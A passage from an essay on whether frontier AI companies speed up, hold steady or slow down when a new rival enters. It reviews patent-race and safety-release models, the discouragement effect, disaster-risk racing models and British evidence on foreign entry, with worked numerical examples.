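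Ming-Jer Chen, who studies business strategy, proposed in *Competitor Analysis and Interfirm Rivalry* (1996) that a company responds to a rival only if it notices the rival and has both the motive and the means to respond. Kmart did not meet the first condition. Its executives ignored early internal warnings about Walmart, according to *Responding to Competitors’ Moves*, a business textbook chapter, and competition with Walmart later drove Kmart into bankruptcy.

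A strong motive to respond can also make a firm cautious. Chen and MacMillan found in 1992 that American airlines were more likely to respond when a competitor attacked a market they depended on, but tended to respond more slowly in those markets. Gatignon and colleagues quote Chen and MacMillan as saying the airlines were slower "for fear of precipitating escalation".

Robinson argued that firms in a growing market tend to run near full capacity and have little money or equipment to spare, so they shouldn't react much to entry. This is very close to the argument about AI companies and their ceiling. Most of the evidence that Gatignon and colleagues collected contradicts Robinson's prediction. In Robinson's own data, retaliation was linked to high growth, and a later study with different data found the same link. Bowman and Gatignon found that responses in growing markets were also quicker.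 The one exception looked only at advertising.

Frontier developers can test a new rival's model on the day it comes out, so they are unlikely to overlook a serious entrant. OpenAI and Anthropic are also unlikely to ignore one, because they depend almost entirely on this market. The main remaining reason they might not respond is a lack of means, but AI is growing very fast, and evidence from other growing markets tends to count against that explanation.

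However, these studies recorded prices, advertising and product launches, all of which a company can change without doing research any faster. When MCI started a new service for collect calls, AT&T launched a nearly identical one within two months, but AT&T may already have had the technology. An AI company with no spare chips could likewise cut its prices or release a finished model early. These studies are therefore weak evidence about development speed, whether or not they found that incumbents responded.

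### What a steady trend can hide

Companies that constantly react to each other can also produce a steady trend. In the worked example, two incumbents with a slope of 0.5 settle at a speed of 20 each, and a graph of their progress would be a straight line. Each would go at only 10 without a rival, so half of their speed comes from rivalry, but the graph wouldn't show this. Epoch AI's two-year trend can't show how much of the speed came from rivalry either, because several strong companies were competing throughout.

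A single entrant's effect would also be hard to see. The entrant in that example made each incumbent 20 percent faster. If points on the index correspond to speed, a rise of 14 points a year would become 16.8, or 2.8 more after a full year. Claude Fable 5.2 alone raised the record by 5 points. The steady trend is decent evidence against a huge reaction to each new rival, but a 20 percent reaction could go unnoticed.

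A new rival can also loosen the limits on inputs. A frightened board may approve a data centre that it would have rejected the year before, and investors may pay for it. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this. The sixfold growth in 2023 came in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so chip supply could then grow much faster than it does now. But fear of OpenAI may not have caused that growth, since ChatGPT also showed that customers wanted the product.

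If the ceiling does move, the entrant's effect may come late. Suppose the two incumbents have a ceiling of 15 and go at 15 both before and after the entrant arrives, so the entrant seems to have changed nothing. Then new data centres raise the ceiling to 25, and the incumbents settle at 24, when they would have settled at 20 without the entrant. One company can raise its own ceiling sooner by outbidding another for existing chips, but the industry as a whole has to wait for new factories and power supplies.

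An entrant can slow incumbents down by bidding for chips and researchers. This drives up the price of both, which lowers the profit an incumbent makes from going slightly faster. By the marginal-profit test, that pushes the companies' speeds towards being strategic substitutes, even if the companies don't compete for customers.

Suppose the supply of chips is fixed for now and an entrant takes 10 percent of it, so each incumbent gets 10 percent fewer than it otherwise would. If the incumbents' supply grows 2.5-fold a year, they reach any given amount of computing power about six weeks later than they would have. If two equal incumbents share equally with a third company, each loses a third of its chips and the delay is a little over five months.

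The field has the same number of chips in both cases. Its total pace may barely change if the entrant uses its share as well as the incumbents would have, and may fall if the entrant spends its first year repeating the incumbents' work. The pace would rise if the entrant outbid buyers outside frontier AI, because those chips would add to the field's supply.

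## The view that incumbents wait or give way

An incumbent with all the chips it wants may still slow down when a new rival arrives. It may think the rival is so likely to win that further research would waste money. Or it may think the technology is risky and prefer to let the rival release it first and see what happens.

Economists call the tendency of a competitor with little hope of winning to cut its effort or quit the *discouragement effect*. It can only happen in a race where one side can get ahead. In Glenn Loury's 1979 patent-race model, each firm also does less research as rivals join, but for a different reason, because no firm is ever ahead or behind.

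### Why a company that falls behind may quit

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, studied a patent race between two firms, each of which has to complete two steps to win. The first step might be finding a workable idea, and the second turning it into a design. Each step has a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a firm completes it if it hasn't already. Everyone can see when a firm completes the first step.

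Suppose the patent is worth 10, research costs 2 a year, the hazard rate is 0.5 a year for either step, and firms discount future money at 5 percent a year. If both firms are on the last step, each one's chance of winning is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 a year, and it pays 2. Since either firm may end the race, the race ends at a rate of 1 a year. Being in this position is therefore worth

(5 − 2)/(0.05 + 1) = 2.86

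Now suppose the leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. Drawing level would be worth 2.86 to the follower. Its chance of completing the first step is 0.5 a year, so a year of research brings in 1.43 on average but costs 2. The follower therefore quits, even though it would have a 25 percent chance of winning if it carried on.

Entering was still the right decision. A leader with no rival left is in a position worth 3/0.55 = 5.45, and at the start each firm has a 0.5 chance a year of becoming that leader. That chance is worth 2.73 a year, which is more than the cost.

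An entrant that completes a decisive step first could therefore drive out an incumbent. But with the same costs, the follower stays in if the patent is worth more than 12.4. A company that expects AGI to be worth many times what it costs to build has little reason to quit just because it is one step behind, as long as its investors agree.

A much smaller lead can be enough if the follower has no way of overtaking. In another of Fudenberg and colleagues' models, the race has only one step, and a firm's hazard rate (its chance of success at any moment) rises with its experience. The firm that started later could win by luck, but it could never become the favourite. Both firms lose money at first, and the market is too small for both to race to the end at a profit. The earlier firm will be the first to gain enough experience for staying in to be worthwhile whatever its rival does. The later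 firm would still be losing money at that point and would have to quit. It foresees this and quits immediately, however short the head start.

### How the leader can relax

Once its rival has quit, the leader has less reason to hurry. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only player. The rival affects the winner's pace only in the opening stage, if at all.

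A simplified version appears in a textbook chapter by Osborne (2004), *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player can stand still, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. The first to finish wins a prize worth between 6 and 7. If one player is two steps from the finish and the other is three, the one behind never moves, and the leader takes one step at a time, as a player with no rival would. If one is two steps away and the other is one, whoever moves first wins, so the player two steps away will take both steps at once if it moves first.

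The player behind stands still because it knows the leader would respond to any move with a double step. This threat only works if the leader has the resources to carry it out. When both players start three steps from the finish, the one who moves first wins by spending 3, but it must be able to spend 5 if its rival also moves. An incumbent that is already using all its chips may be unable to speed up, so the limit that stops it from reacting to an entrant may also stop it from deterring the entrant.

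In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) model two firms that choose how hard to work at each of two steps. A firm's effort is its hazard rate, meaning its chance per unit of time of completing the step it is on. The table shows the results of their equations if running a laboratory costs 10 plus the square of the effort and firms don't discount the future.

| Position | Effort, prize of 20 | Effort, prize of 40 |
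|---|---|---|
| One firm, no rival | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Both need two steps | 5.2 each | 7.6 each |
| Leader needs one step, follower two | Leader 3.2, follower quits | Leader 8.2, follower 5.3 |
| Both need one step | 7.1 each | 13.6 each |

With a prize of 20, if both firms still need two steps when the entrant arrives, the incumbent speeds up from 3.2 to 5.2. Once either firm completes its first step, the other quits and the leader slows to 3.2. If the incumbent had completed its first step before the entrant arrived, the entrant wouldn't start, and the incumbent would stay at 3.2. An entrant can therefore cause a burst of effort that ends once one firm takes a clear lead.

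With a prize of 40, the follower stays in but works less hard than it did at the start. If it catches up, both firms speed up sharply. With these costs, each firm's best effort is half of what it stands to gain from the next breakthrough, and level firms stand to gain the most. When both need one step, each firm's position is worth 12.8, so winning adds 27.2. In an uneven race, the leader's position is already worth 23.6, so winning adds only 16.4. The follower's position is worth 2.2, and drawing level would add 10.6.

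Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader always works harder than the follower, and that both work harder if the follower catches up. It is less certain how each firm's effort changes when one pulls ahead. A firm that takes the lead may speed up because it is closer to the prize, even if its rival quits. In their simulations, a follower that stayed in the race never increased its effort after falling behind, but they also constructed an example in which it did.

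In the main model of Harris and Vickers's later paper, *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader again works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes. There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), Kassab and Xie randomly paired people in laboratory patent races and found that average effort was highest when the two were tied.

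In Grossman and Shapiro's model, the firms' efforts are strategic complements at every stage, because if neither firm's position changes, more effort by one makes the other want to work harder. The follower is discouraged by the step its rival has completed, so these results don't quite amount to a downward-sloping reaction function. A faster entrant could therefore make an incumbent hurry this year and give up next year. Someone who only compared the incumbent's effort before and after the entrant's breakthrough would see it fall and might mistake the two companies' speeds for substitutes.

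### What keeps a follower in

In the two-step races, luck can help the follower catch up or take the lead. Fudenberg and colleagues show that hidden progress has a similar effect in a third model, where research involves no luck but each firm learns what its rival has done only at the end of each period. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one.

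Suppose the prize is 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 4. The leader needs one step and the follower needs two. If the follower were certain to quit, the leader would take one step to save money, and the follower could then tie by taking two. If the follower were certain to take two steps, the leader would do the same and win. In equilibrium, both therefore randomize. The leader takes two steps 60 percent of the time and one step otherwise. The follower takes two steps 30 percent of the time and quits otherwise. The follower catches up only 12 percent of the time, when it takes two steps and the leader takes one.

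A follower that is two or more steps behind always quits, and the leader continues at the cheaper pace. If the firms are level and not too far from the finish, both take two steps at a time. Followers quit sooner when they get news about the rival faster. If firms see each other's progress twice as often, a follower can survive only half as large a gap.

A follower can also take bigger risks. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that isn't far behind stays in the contest because a risky move might let it catch up, but it drops out if the gap becomes substantial. When the risky move has no variance, luck can't help the follower, and a tiny lead is again enough to end the contest.

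Luck plays a part in frontier AI, and progress is partly hidden because rivals can't test a model still in training. Leads have also been short. Gemini 4 Argon's three-point gap on Epoch AI's index, for example, was about eleven weeks of progress at the recent rate. A company eleven weeks behind that may have something better in development is close to the position in which these economic models predict the most effort.

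Rivals are discouraged only when they can see the leader's advantage and don't expect to overcome it. This could explain why some companies have stopped training frontier models, although a company may also stop because it has run out of money. The economic models discussed here have only two firms, so when one quits, the other has no rival left. If one of four AI companies quits and the other three are nearly level, those three have no reason to slow down.

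### Letting a rival test the technology

An incumbent that is level with its rivals might still wait if releasing a new technology is dangerous. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, modelled two firms that each have an AI system ready and can release it in either of two periods. Each system may be unsafe. If a firm releases its system in the first period, both firms learn for certain whether that system is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws the system and pays for the harm.

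A firm that waits can test its system privately during the first period. The test never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. The firm also learns about its own system from a rival's release, because the two systems' risks are correlated. Choi and colleagues assume this correlation because most AI systems are built from a small set of similar models and may share their flaws.

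A firm that waits loses market share. If one firm releases a safe system early and the other releases one later, the early firm keeps more than half of the market because it has had longer to collect data from users, who may also find it hard to switch.

Suppose the technology has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, and the two firms' systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. A firm with the market to itself earns 1 in each of two periods if its system is safe and loses 1 once if it is unsafe. If both firms release early, they split the gains and losses equally. Each earns 0.5 in both periods if the systems are safe and loses 0.5 once if they aren't, for an average of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.10.

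If only the rival releases early, the waiting firm takes no risk. It enters in the second period if the rival's system turned out to be safe. When the early firm keeps 60 percent of the market, waiting is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 on average, which is better than releasing at the same time as the rival. Choi and colleagues' formulas give these average payoffs to a firm:

| Test catches unsafe system | Early firm keeps | Rival releases: release too | Rival releases: wait | Rival waits: release | Rival waits: wait too | Equilibrium |
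|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | One releases, one waits |
| 90% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.14 | Both wait |
| 90% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 | Both release or both wait |
| 90% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 | Both release |

In the top row, early releases are strategic substitutes. The test is poor, so a firm prefers to release if its rival waits, but to wait and learn if its rival releases. If an entrant released a model first, an incumbent in this position would hold back the one it had been about to release.

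With the better test and the same market shares, both firms wait, since they can learn most of what they need to know from private testing. When the early firm keeps 90 percent of the market, each firm releases early whatever its rival does. Each then gets a payoff of 0.10 instead of the 0.14 it would get if both waited, a result Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

When the early firm keeps 80 percent, each firm wants to match its rival. Both would be better off waiting, but if each expects the other to release, both release. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. An entrant could start such a race just by making the incumbent expect an early release.

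### When a rival's release makes a firm more eager

According to Choi and colleagues, a rival's early release strengthens a firm's incentive to release early if the firm learns more from its own private testing than from the rival's experience. The precise condition is that a firm whose system has passed its own test would still be willing to release it after seeing the rival's system fail. Such a firm has little to learn by letting its rival go first, so it would mainly lose market share by waiting.

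If the risk is still 60 percent but the correlation between the two systems is 0.5 instead of 1, a failure of the rival's system raises the chance that the firm's own system is unsafe to 80 percent. Passing a test that catches 90 percent of unsafe systems lowers that chance to 29 percent. Releasing is worthwhile below 50 percent, so the firm releases and the condition holds. If the test catches only 60 percent of unsafe systems, the chance after a pass is still 62 percent. The firm would then stay out, so it can gain by waiting for its rival's result.

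This condition is sufficient for the effect but not necessary. In the example where the early firm keeps 80 percent, the systems are identical, so a firm can learn everything from its rival's experience. A rival's release still makes the firm want to release, because the threat to its market share outweighs what it would learn by waiting.

The effect also depends on how firms share losses. When the private test is perfect, a firm has nothing to learn from its rival, but releasing together still halves each firm's expected loss in the first period. If the gain from being first is larger than the full loss, a firm releases early whatever its rival does. If the gain is between half the loss and the full loss, it releases early only if its rival does, and if the gain is smaller, it waits. These results assume that a firm with half the market pays for half the harm. A company that had to pay for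 all the harm its own system caused, whatever its market share, would have less reason to follow a rival.

In Choi and colleagues' model, firms can be too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on how likely a system is to be unsafe. When the two periods are weighted equally and the loss from an unsafe system equals the profit from a safe one, moderate risks can lead to a race to the bottom. At higher risks, firms can wait longer than would maximise their joint profits, because each hopes the other will experiment. If the chance that a system is unsafe is above about 73 percent, no firm releases early, which also maximises their joint profits.

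A firm may wait even when the two systems' risks are unrelated. If the rival's system will probably fail and have to be withdrawn, the firm that waited could have the whole market to itself.

All of this assumes that an unsafe system does its harm promptly and that the firm can withdraw it. That is plausible for a model that gives bad medical advice, but much less so for one whose faults stay hidden for years. And if a catastrophe destroyed both firms, the one that waited could not use anything it had learned.

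The choice in this model is also about release dates. Both firms already have a system, and neither decides how fast to develop the next one. A company can hold back a finished system while it trains the successor, and the finished system may help with that research. Choi and colleagues note that a lab with better internal models than its competitors will make faster progress on the next version. An incumbent that waits for an entrant to release first could speed up its research by using the chips that would otherwise serve customers.

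## Why models of the same race give opposite answers

In *Market Structure and Innovation*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Loury (1979) found that each firm in a patent race does less research when rivals join. In a reformulation with the same title in the same journal, Lee and Wilde (1980) found that each firm does more. They kept Loury's race and changed only how the firms pay for research.

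In both models, several firms try to make the same discovery, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize V. A firm's success rate h is its yearly hazard rate for the discovery. The firm spends x, discounts future money at rate r, and faces rivals with a combined success rate of H. More spending raises h, though each further unit eventually adds less.

### Paying at the start

Loury's firms pay x once, before the race begins, and this fixes their success rates until somebody wins. The race is still on at time t with probability e<sup>−(h+H)t</sup>. The firm then has a chance of h per year of winning, and money that arrives at time t is worth e<sup>−rt</sup> as much as money today. Adding this up over all future dates gives a payoff of

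hV/(h + H + r) − x

If the firm raises h a little, its expected reward rises by V times

(H + r)/(h + H + r)<sup>2</sup>

A faster rival affects this expression in two opposing ways. It shortens the expected length of the race, which is 1/(h + H + r) after discounting, so the firm has less time to benefit from the speed it paid for. It also increases the gain from winning now rather than staying in the race, which is a fraction (H + r)/(h + H + r) of the prize, because a firm that doesn't win now is more likely to lose.

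With h = 0.5 and r = 0.05, the expression is 0.444 when H is 0.2, 0.5 when H is 0.45, and 0.437 when H is 1. It peaks where H + r equals h, so a faster rival makes a firm want to speed up only if the firm's own success rate is higher than H + r. A firm with an equally fast rival can't meet this condition, because H is then at least as large as h. A monopolist easily meets it, and because the expression is only 0.165 at H = 0, the first entrant gives the monopolist a strong reason to hurry.

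### Paying until somebody wins

Lee and Wilde's firms pay x every year until the race ends. The expected cost is x times the expected length of the race, so the value of being in the race is

W = (hV − x)/(h + H + r)

Suppose a firm spends one more unit a year for the rest of the race, and this raises its success rate by h′. A success brings in V but ends a race that was worth W to the firm, so the extra spending is worthwhile if

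h′(V − W) > 1

The length of the race no longer matters, because the extra cost and the extra chance of success both stop when somebody wins. That leaves only the gain from winning now, V − W. If the race was worth being in, a faster rival lowers W and so raises V − W. With a prize of 10, a yearly cost of 2 and the same h and r as before, V − W is 6 when H is 0.2, 7 when H is 0.45, and 8.1 when H is 1.

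Both models in the next table use a prize of 10, a discount rate of 5 percent and the same cost curve. A success rate of h costs 5h<sup>2</sup>, paid once in Loury's model and every year in Lee and Wilde's.

| Firms | Loury: each firm's success rate | Loury: combined | Lee and Wilde: each firm's success rate | Lee and Wilde: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
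| 3 | 0.47 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.72 | 0.86 | 3.44 |

When a fourth firm enters, the other three slow down by 8 percent in Loury's model and speed up by 7 percent in Lee and Wilde's, but the discovery comes sooner in both. Loury showed that the earlier discovery is a general result if reactions are stable, meaning that a small increase in one firm's research causes only a small cut in the others' research.

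### Data centres and running research

AI companies pay for research in both ways. They can stop paying for salaries, electricity and chips rented by the month once somebody has won, so those costs fit Lee and Wilde's model. A ten-year lease on a data centre is closer to Loury's, even though the bills arrive monthly, because the company owes the money whoever wins.

Chips a company already owns also fit Lee and Wilde's model. A company that uses them for research gives up the money they could earn by serving customers, and it can switch them back at any time. In Gan's model, where companies choose between these two uses, installed computing power doubles every six months whatever they do.

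A data centre also keeps some of its value after a lost race, since the company can use it to serve customers or rent it out. Only the cost it couldn't recover belongs in Loury's x. But even a fairly small unrecoverable cost can reverse the result. If the firms in the table pay some of the cost at the start and the rest year by year, their speeds change from complements to substitutes once about a third of expected spending is up front with three firms, or a fifth with four.

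The same entrant could therefore make an incumbent move chips from serving customers to research this month and order fewer chips for the year after next. In Loury's model, an incumbent that had paid for everything before the entrant appeared would do neither, because its success rate would already be fixed.

Both models assume that past research doesn't improve a firm's current chances, which leaves out an important feature of AI development. As Fudenberg and colleagues pointed out, no firm can ever pull ahead under this assumption. Gilbert warns in *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?* that results from models of this type do not carry over to other plausible kinds of research.

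### What the loser gets

Loury's and Lee and Wilde's losers get nothing. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, let the loser collect something too, for example by imitating the winner. If the loser gets L, the value of being in Lee and Wilde's race becomes

W = (hV + HL − x)/(h + H + r)

A faster rival now makes the firm more likely to lose and also brings L sooner. If L is less than W, the rival's speed hurts the firm, so the firm speeds up. If L is more than W, the firm would rather its rival finished first, so it slows down.

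With the numbers used above (a prize of 10, a yearly cost of 2 and a success rate of 0.5), the change comes at L = 5.45, which is also what the race would be worth to the firm without a rival. A firm that would get 8 from losing is better off with a fast rival than with none, while a firm that would get 2 is worse off.

In Doraszelski's example, two firms race to make a discovery, and the winner gets 0.23. If the loser gets nothing, each firm sets its effort at 0.167, about twice the 0.085 that would be best for them jointly. If the loser can copy the discovery immediately and for free, each firm sets its effort at 0.073, less than the 0.129 that would be best for them jointly.

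An AI company's payoff from losing the race depends partly on what its rivals publish. Gan considers an extreme case where every company publishes its capability research immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each company's research advances all of them and increases the danger. The companies slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, using 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research instead of 50 percent. Real releases would have a weaker effect, because they come late and companies keep some of their work private.

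An incumbent's existing business also affects how much it gains from innovating. Suppose its old product is worth 6 and a new one, worth 10, would make the old one obsolete. If no rival is likely to develop the new product, success adds only 4. If a rival is about to, the old product will become obsolete anyway, so success is worth the full 10. That is why the monopolist in a 1983 model by Jennifer Reinganum, which Gilbert describes, has little reason to do research until a competitor looks likely to succeed. Even then, it does less research than the competitor. In an earlier model by Gilbert and David Newbery, the incumbent spends more than the entrant because the highest spender is certain to win and the incumbent has a monopoly to protect. Reinganum's model reverses that ranking by making success uncertain and the old product obsolete.

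### Percentage gains and the risk of disaster

A possible disaster changes the incumbent's calculation because it threatens the profits the company already has. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve their technology at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the more advanced firm keeps going, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

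The firms therefore choose how far to go, and can't choose how fast. (The same economists' later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms choose their speed.)

Another month of development raises all of a firm's later profits by some percentage but carries some chance of destroying them. If the rival's technology doesn't change, the firm should continue as long as the percentage gain exceeds the chance of disaster. A 3 percent gain justifies a 2 percent risk whether the firm earns a million or a billion.

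Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never lowers this percentage gain. Suppose one more step would raise an incumbent's profit from 100 to 110. An entrant then takes some of the incumbent's business, so the incumbent's profit falls to 60, and the step would now raise it to 66. The assumption holds because the gain is still 10 percent, but in money the gain has dropped from 10 to 6. By the marginal-profit test, the firms' choices would be strategic substitutes. If the step cost 8, the incumbent would have taken it before the entrant arrived but not after.

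The assumption holds in many standard models of competition, but together with the lack of a separate research cost, it rules out the discouragement effect. In the model, a follower whose market share rises from 1 to 2 percent doubles its profit and so has every reason to continue, whereas a real follower would also have to pay for the training run.

Fudenberg and Koh use this assumption to derive a lower and an upper bound on how far the more advanced firm goes. The lower bound is the point where a monopolist would stop. The last firm to stop has a rival that may have made some progress, so its percentage gain is at least as large as a monopolist's, and it goes at least as far.

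The upper bound is the point where a firm level with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to advance no further. If both firms reach this point and one stops, the other sees this and no longer gains by continuing, so it stops too. Each firm can therefore stop without being left behind, and neither goes past this point. This argument assumes that each firm immediately sees when the other stops.

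How much competition matters depends on the distance between the two bounds. In one example, firms divide a market according to how advanced they are, and the danger grows as technology improves. With typical numbers from the paper, a monopolist would stop at a technology level of 1.9, while the upper bound is 3.5, which at least one equilibrium reaches. If a third firm shares the same market, the upper bound rises to 3.9, because a firm with a third of the customers has more left to win than a firm with half.

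In another example, firms compete on quantity, and better technology lowers their costs. A monopolist would stop after cutting its costs by 40 percent, and two competitors would stop at or before 44 percent. Competition makes little difference in this example, even though the firms face a similar choice between profit and danger.

### Whose danger it is

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader's technology creates danger, so a second company just behind adds none of its own. In Gan's model, every company creates danger, and the effect of a new one depends on how much danger it brings.

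Gan works with the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay would reduce the total danger. A company accepts the delay only if this value is above a hurdle. If the industry's total danger at a given common speed is the same for any number of companies N, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize as a share of everything the companies stand to gain. The factor N appears because each company's share of the danger is 1/N, and N − 1 is its number of rivals.

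If each company instead brings a fixed amount of danger, a newcomer doesn't reduce the part that an incumbent counts. The hurdle is then 3r + 3κπ(N − 1)/N, where the 3 comes from Gan's main case of three companies. In percent a month, the two formulas give:

| Companies | Total danger fixed | Danger per company fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

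In this model, companies do more research when the hurdle is higher, up to the limit on computing power. A fourth company therefore makes the others speed up if total danger is fixed, but may make them slow down slightly if each company adds its own danger.

In the second case, the hurdle is highest at Gan's boundary between strategic complements and substitutes, where N(N − 2) equals the ratio of the prize to the value each company keeps regardless. The hurdle peaks at three companies if the ratio is 3, and at four if it is 8. So if the companies expect a very large prize, a fourth entrant could make them hurry under either assumption.

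Gan fixed the total to isolate the effect of rivalry, not to estimate real danger. A fixed total might suit a laboratory that splits in two. A company that arrives with its own chips and trains its own models probably adds danger, so the right-hand column suits most entrants better.

The prize and the shared danger also reinforce each other, because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates acts as if every private gain from speed were three times as large. Three companies that competed for the prize but counted all the danger would put 3.1 percent of their computing power into capability research. If they counted only a third of the danger but speed didn't affect who won the prize, they would put in 0.33 percent. When they compete for the prize and count only a third of the danger, they put in 50 percent.

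Delay reduces danger in this model only because safety researchers keep learning during it. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even companies that acted together would have no reason to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues avoid the question of what researchers learn during a delay by assuming that companies gain safety directly by giving up speed.

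### When the size of the disaster drops out

A larger disaster would make Gan's companies more careful if it destroyed more of what they stood to gain. In David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, it makes no difference to the decision to race. Two players can each deploy AGI at a cost of I. It is safe with probability p and then worth V, and the player who deploys second gets a share S of that value. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. The payoffs are

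first: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

second: SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected disaster, (1 − p)D, appears in both lines. Going first is therefore better whenever V is above

I/((1 − 2S)p)

and D has gone. Suppose I is 12, p is 0.8, and the second player gets nothing. Each player wants to go first if AGI is worth more than 15. With D = 100, deploying makes an expected profit only if AGI is worth more than 40. Between 15 and 40, both race to do something that each expects to lose by. With D = 1,000, the upper figure rises to 265 and the lower one stays at 15. Tan calls this interval the "suicide region". If the second player got a quarter of the value, the players would want to go first only above 30 instead of 15.

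D cancels out only because the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first may avoid the war altogether. If waiting kept both players safe in the example, D would stay in the calculation, and neither would deploy below 40, or below 265 with the larger disaster. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, the prospect of a big enough disaster can also restrain both sides. Their players decide before the race begins, when each can still hope that the other will hold back.

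The size of the disaster, D, also affects the decision if players think their systems differ in safety. Suppose a company believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Deploying first then reduces its expected loss by a tenth of D. With D = 100, this lowers the AGI value at which it deploys from 15 to 2.5. With D = 1,000, it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium".

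The same formula gives the opposite result for a company that thinks its rival is more careful. If it put the rival's chance of safety at 0.9, it would hold back unless AGI was worth at least 27.5 with the smaller disaster, or 140 with the larger one. Two incumbents that agree on how bad a catastrophe would be could therefore react to the same entrant in opposite ways if only one of them trusts it to be safe.

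## Whether the answer depends on how far behind the entrant is

The same incumbent might speed up against one entrant, ignore another and give way to a third. The *capability gap*, the distance between two developers' technology, could explain the difference. In most of the race models, companies work hardest when they are level. A rival far behind has little effect on them, and one far ahead can cause the discouragement effect. If real companies behave like this, the three views needn't conflict, because they describe incumbents in different positions.

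### Foreign factories in Britain

Aghion, Blundell and colleagues tested this idea on British industry in *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (2007; published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2009). They examined what happened to 5,161 British-owned plants in 180 industries after foreign companies opened new factories in the same industry, using 25,388 yearly observations from 1987 to 1993.

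They measured entry by the share of an industry's workers employed at the newcomers' sites. They chose foreign firms because international companies are likely to use the most advanced technology. To measure how far the incumbents, rather than the entrants, were from the technological frontier, they compared each industry's output per worker with that of the same industry in the United States. About a fifth of the observations by industry and year were less than 3.5 percent behind the American level, and another fifth were at least 50 percent behind.

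A simple comparison could mislead, because a foreign company may pick an industry where it expects the British plants to do badly. Aghion and colleagues therefore based their estimates on the part of entry explained by reforms that made entry easier in some industries than in others: the European Union's Single Market Programme, the Thatcher government's privatisations, and the British competition authority's interventions in mergers and monopolies. This works only if the reforms affected incumbents in no other way, after allowing for imports and profitability. Privatisation could easily have affected them in other ways, but the pattern was the same when they used the European reforms alone.

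They found that one more percentage point of entry changed the incumbents' productivity growth in the following year, in percentage points, by

2.9 − 7.3 × D

where D is the distance from the frontier and is zero for an industry level with its American counterpart. The standard errors are 0.4 and 2.3. Entry therefore helped incumbents' growth where D was below 0.4 and hurt it where D was higher.

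A typical increase in entry (one standard deviation, or only half a percentage point) raised productivity growth by 2 percentage points in industries near the frontier and by 0.7 points in the median industry, but lowered it by 0.6 points in industries far behind. These effects are large, since productivity was growing by about 1 percent a year.

A plant can raise its productivity by copying a newcomer's methods, so Aghion and colleagues also counted the American patents of 174 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange. They found the same pattern, estimating that half a point of extra entry leads to about 29 percent more patents in an industry level with the United States and 15 percent fewer in one far enough behind that D is 0.5.

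Their explanation is that an incumbent near the frontier can survive a strong entrant by innovating, so the threat of entry makes innovation more valuable. An incumbent far behind would probably lose even if its research succeeded, so the threat makes research less worthwhile. They also considered whether incumbents simply learned from the entrants. If so, the industries furthest behind should have gained the most, because they had the most to learn, but they gained the least.

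The entrant's own technology seems to matter too. New British-owned firms, which were less likely to be at the frontier, had no measurable effect on incumbents' productivity or patents. This fits the theory, which predicts that incumbents don't react to an entrant two or more steps behind the newest technology, and that an entrant one step behind spurs incumbents in the middle but has little effect on those at the front. But the British entrants were also about a tenth the size of the foreign ones, so incumbents may have ignored them because they were small.

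Applied to AI, these results suggest that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would innovate more if a company with equally advanced technology entered the market. The effects in Britain were stronger among plants likely to be industry leaders, which makes the comparison a little more convincing.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. A new frontier AI company may employ far more than half a percent of its industry's workers. The British plants had 263 employees on average, and many could raise productivity by adopting methods already used in America. A company at the AI frontier has to find new methods itself. With only a few companies, each also has to consider how its reaction will affect what the others do.

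The finding that entry discourages some incumbents from innovating is less likely to apply to AI than the finding that it encourages others, because AI companies that expect an enormous prize have less reason to give up. A British plant that hurried did not put its competitors' lives at risk, so we can't tell from these data whether the incumbents that innovated more would also have been less careful if it had.

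### When rivals can see the gap

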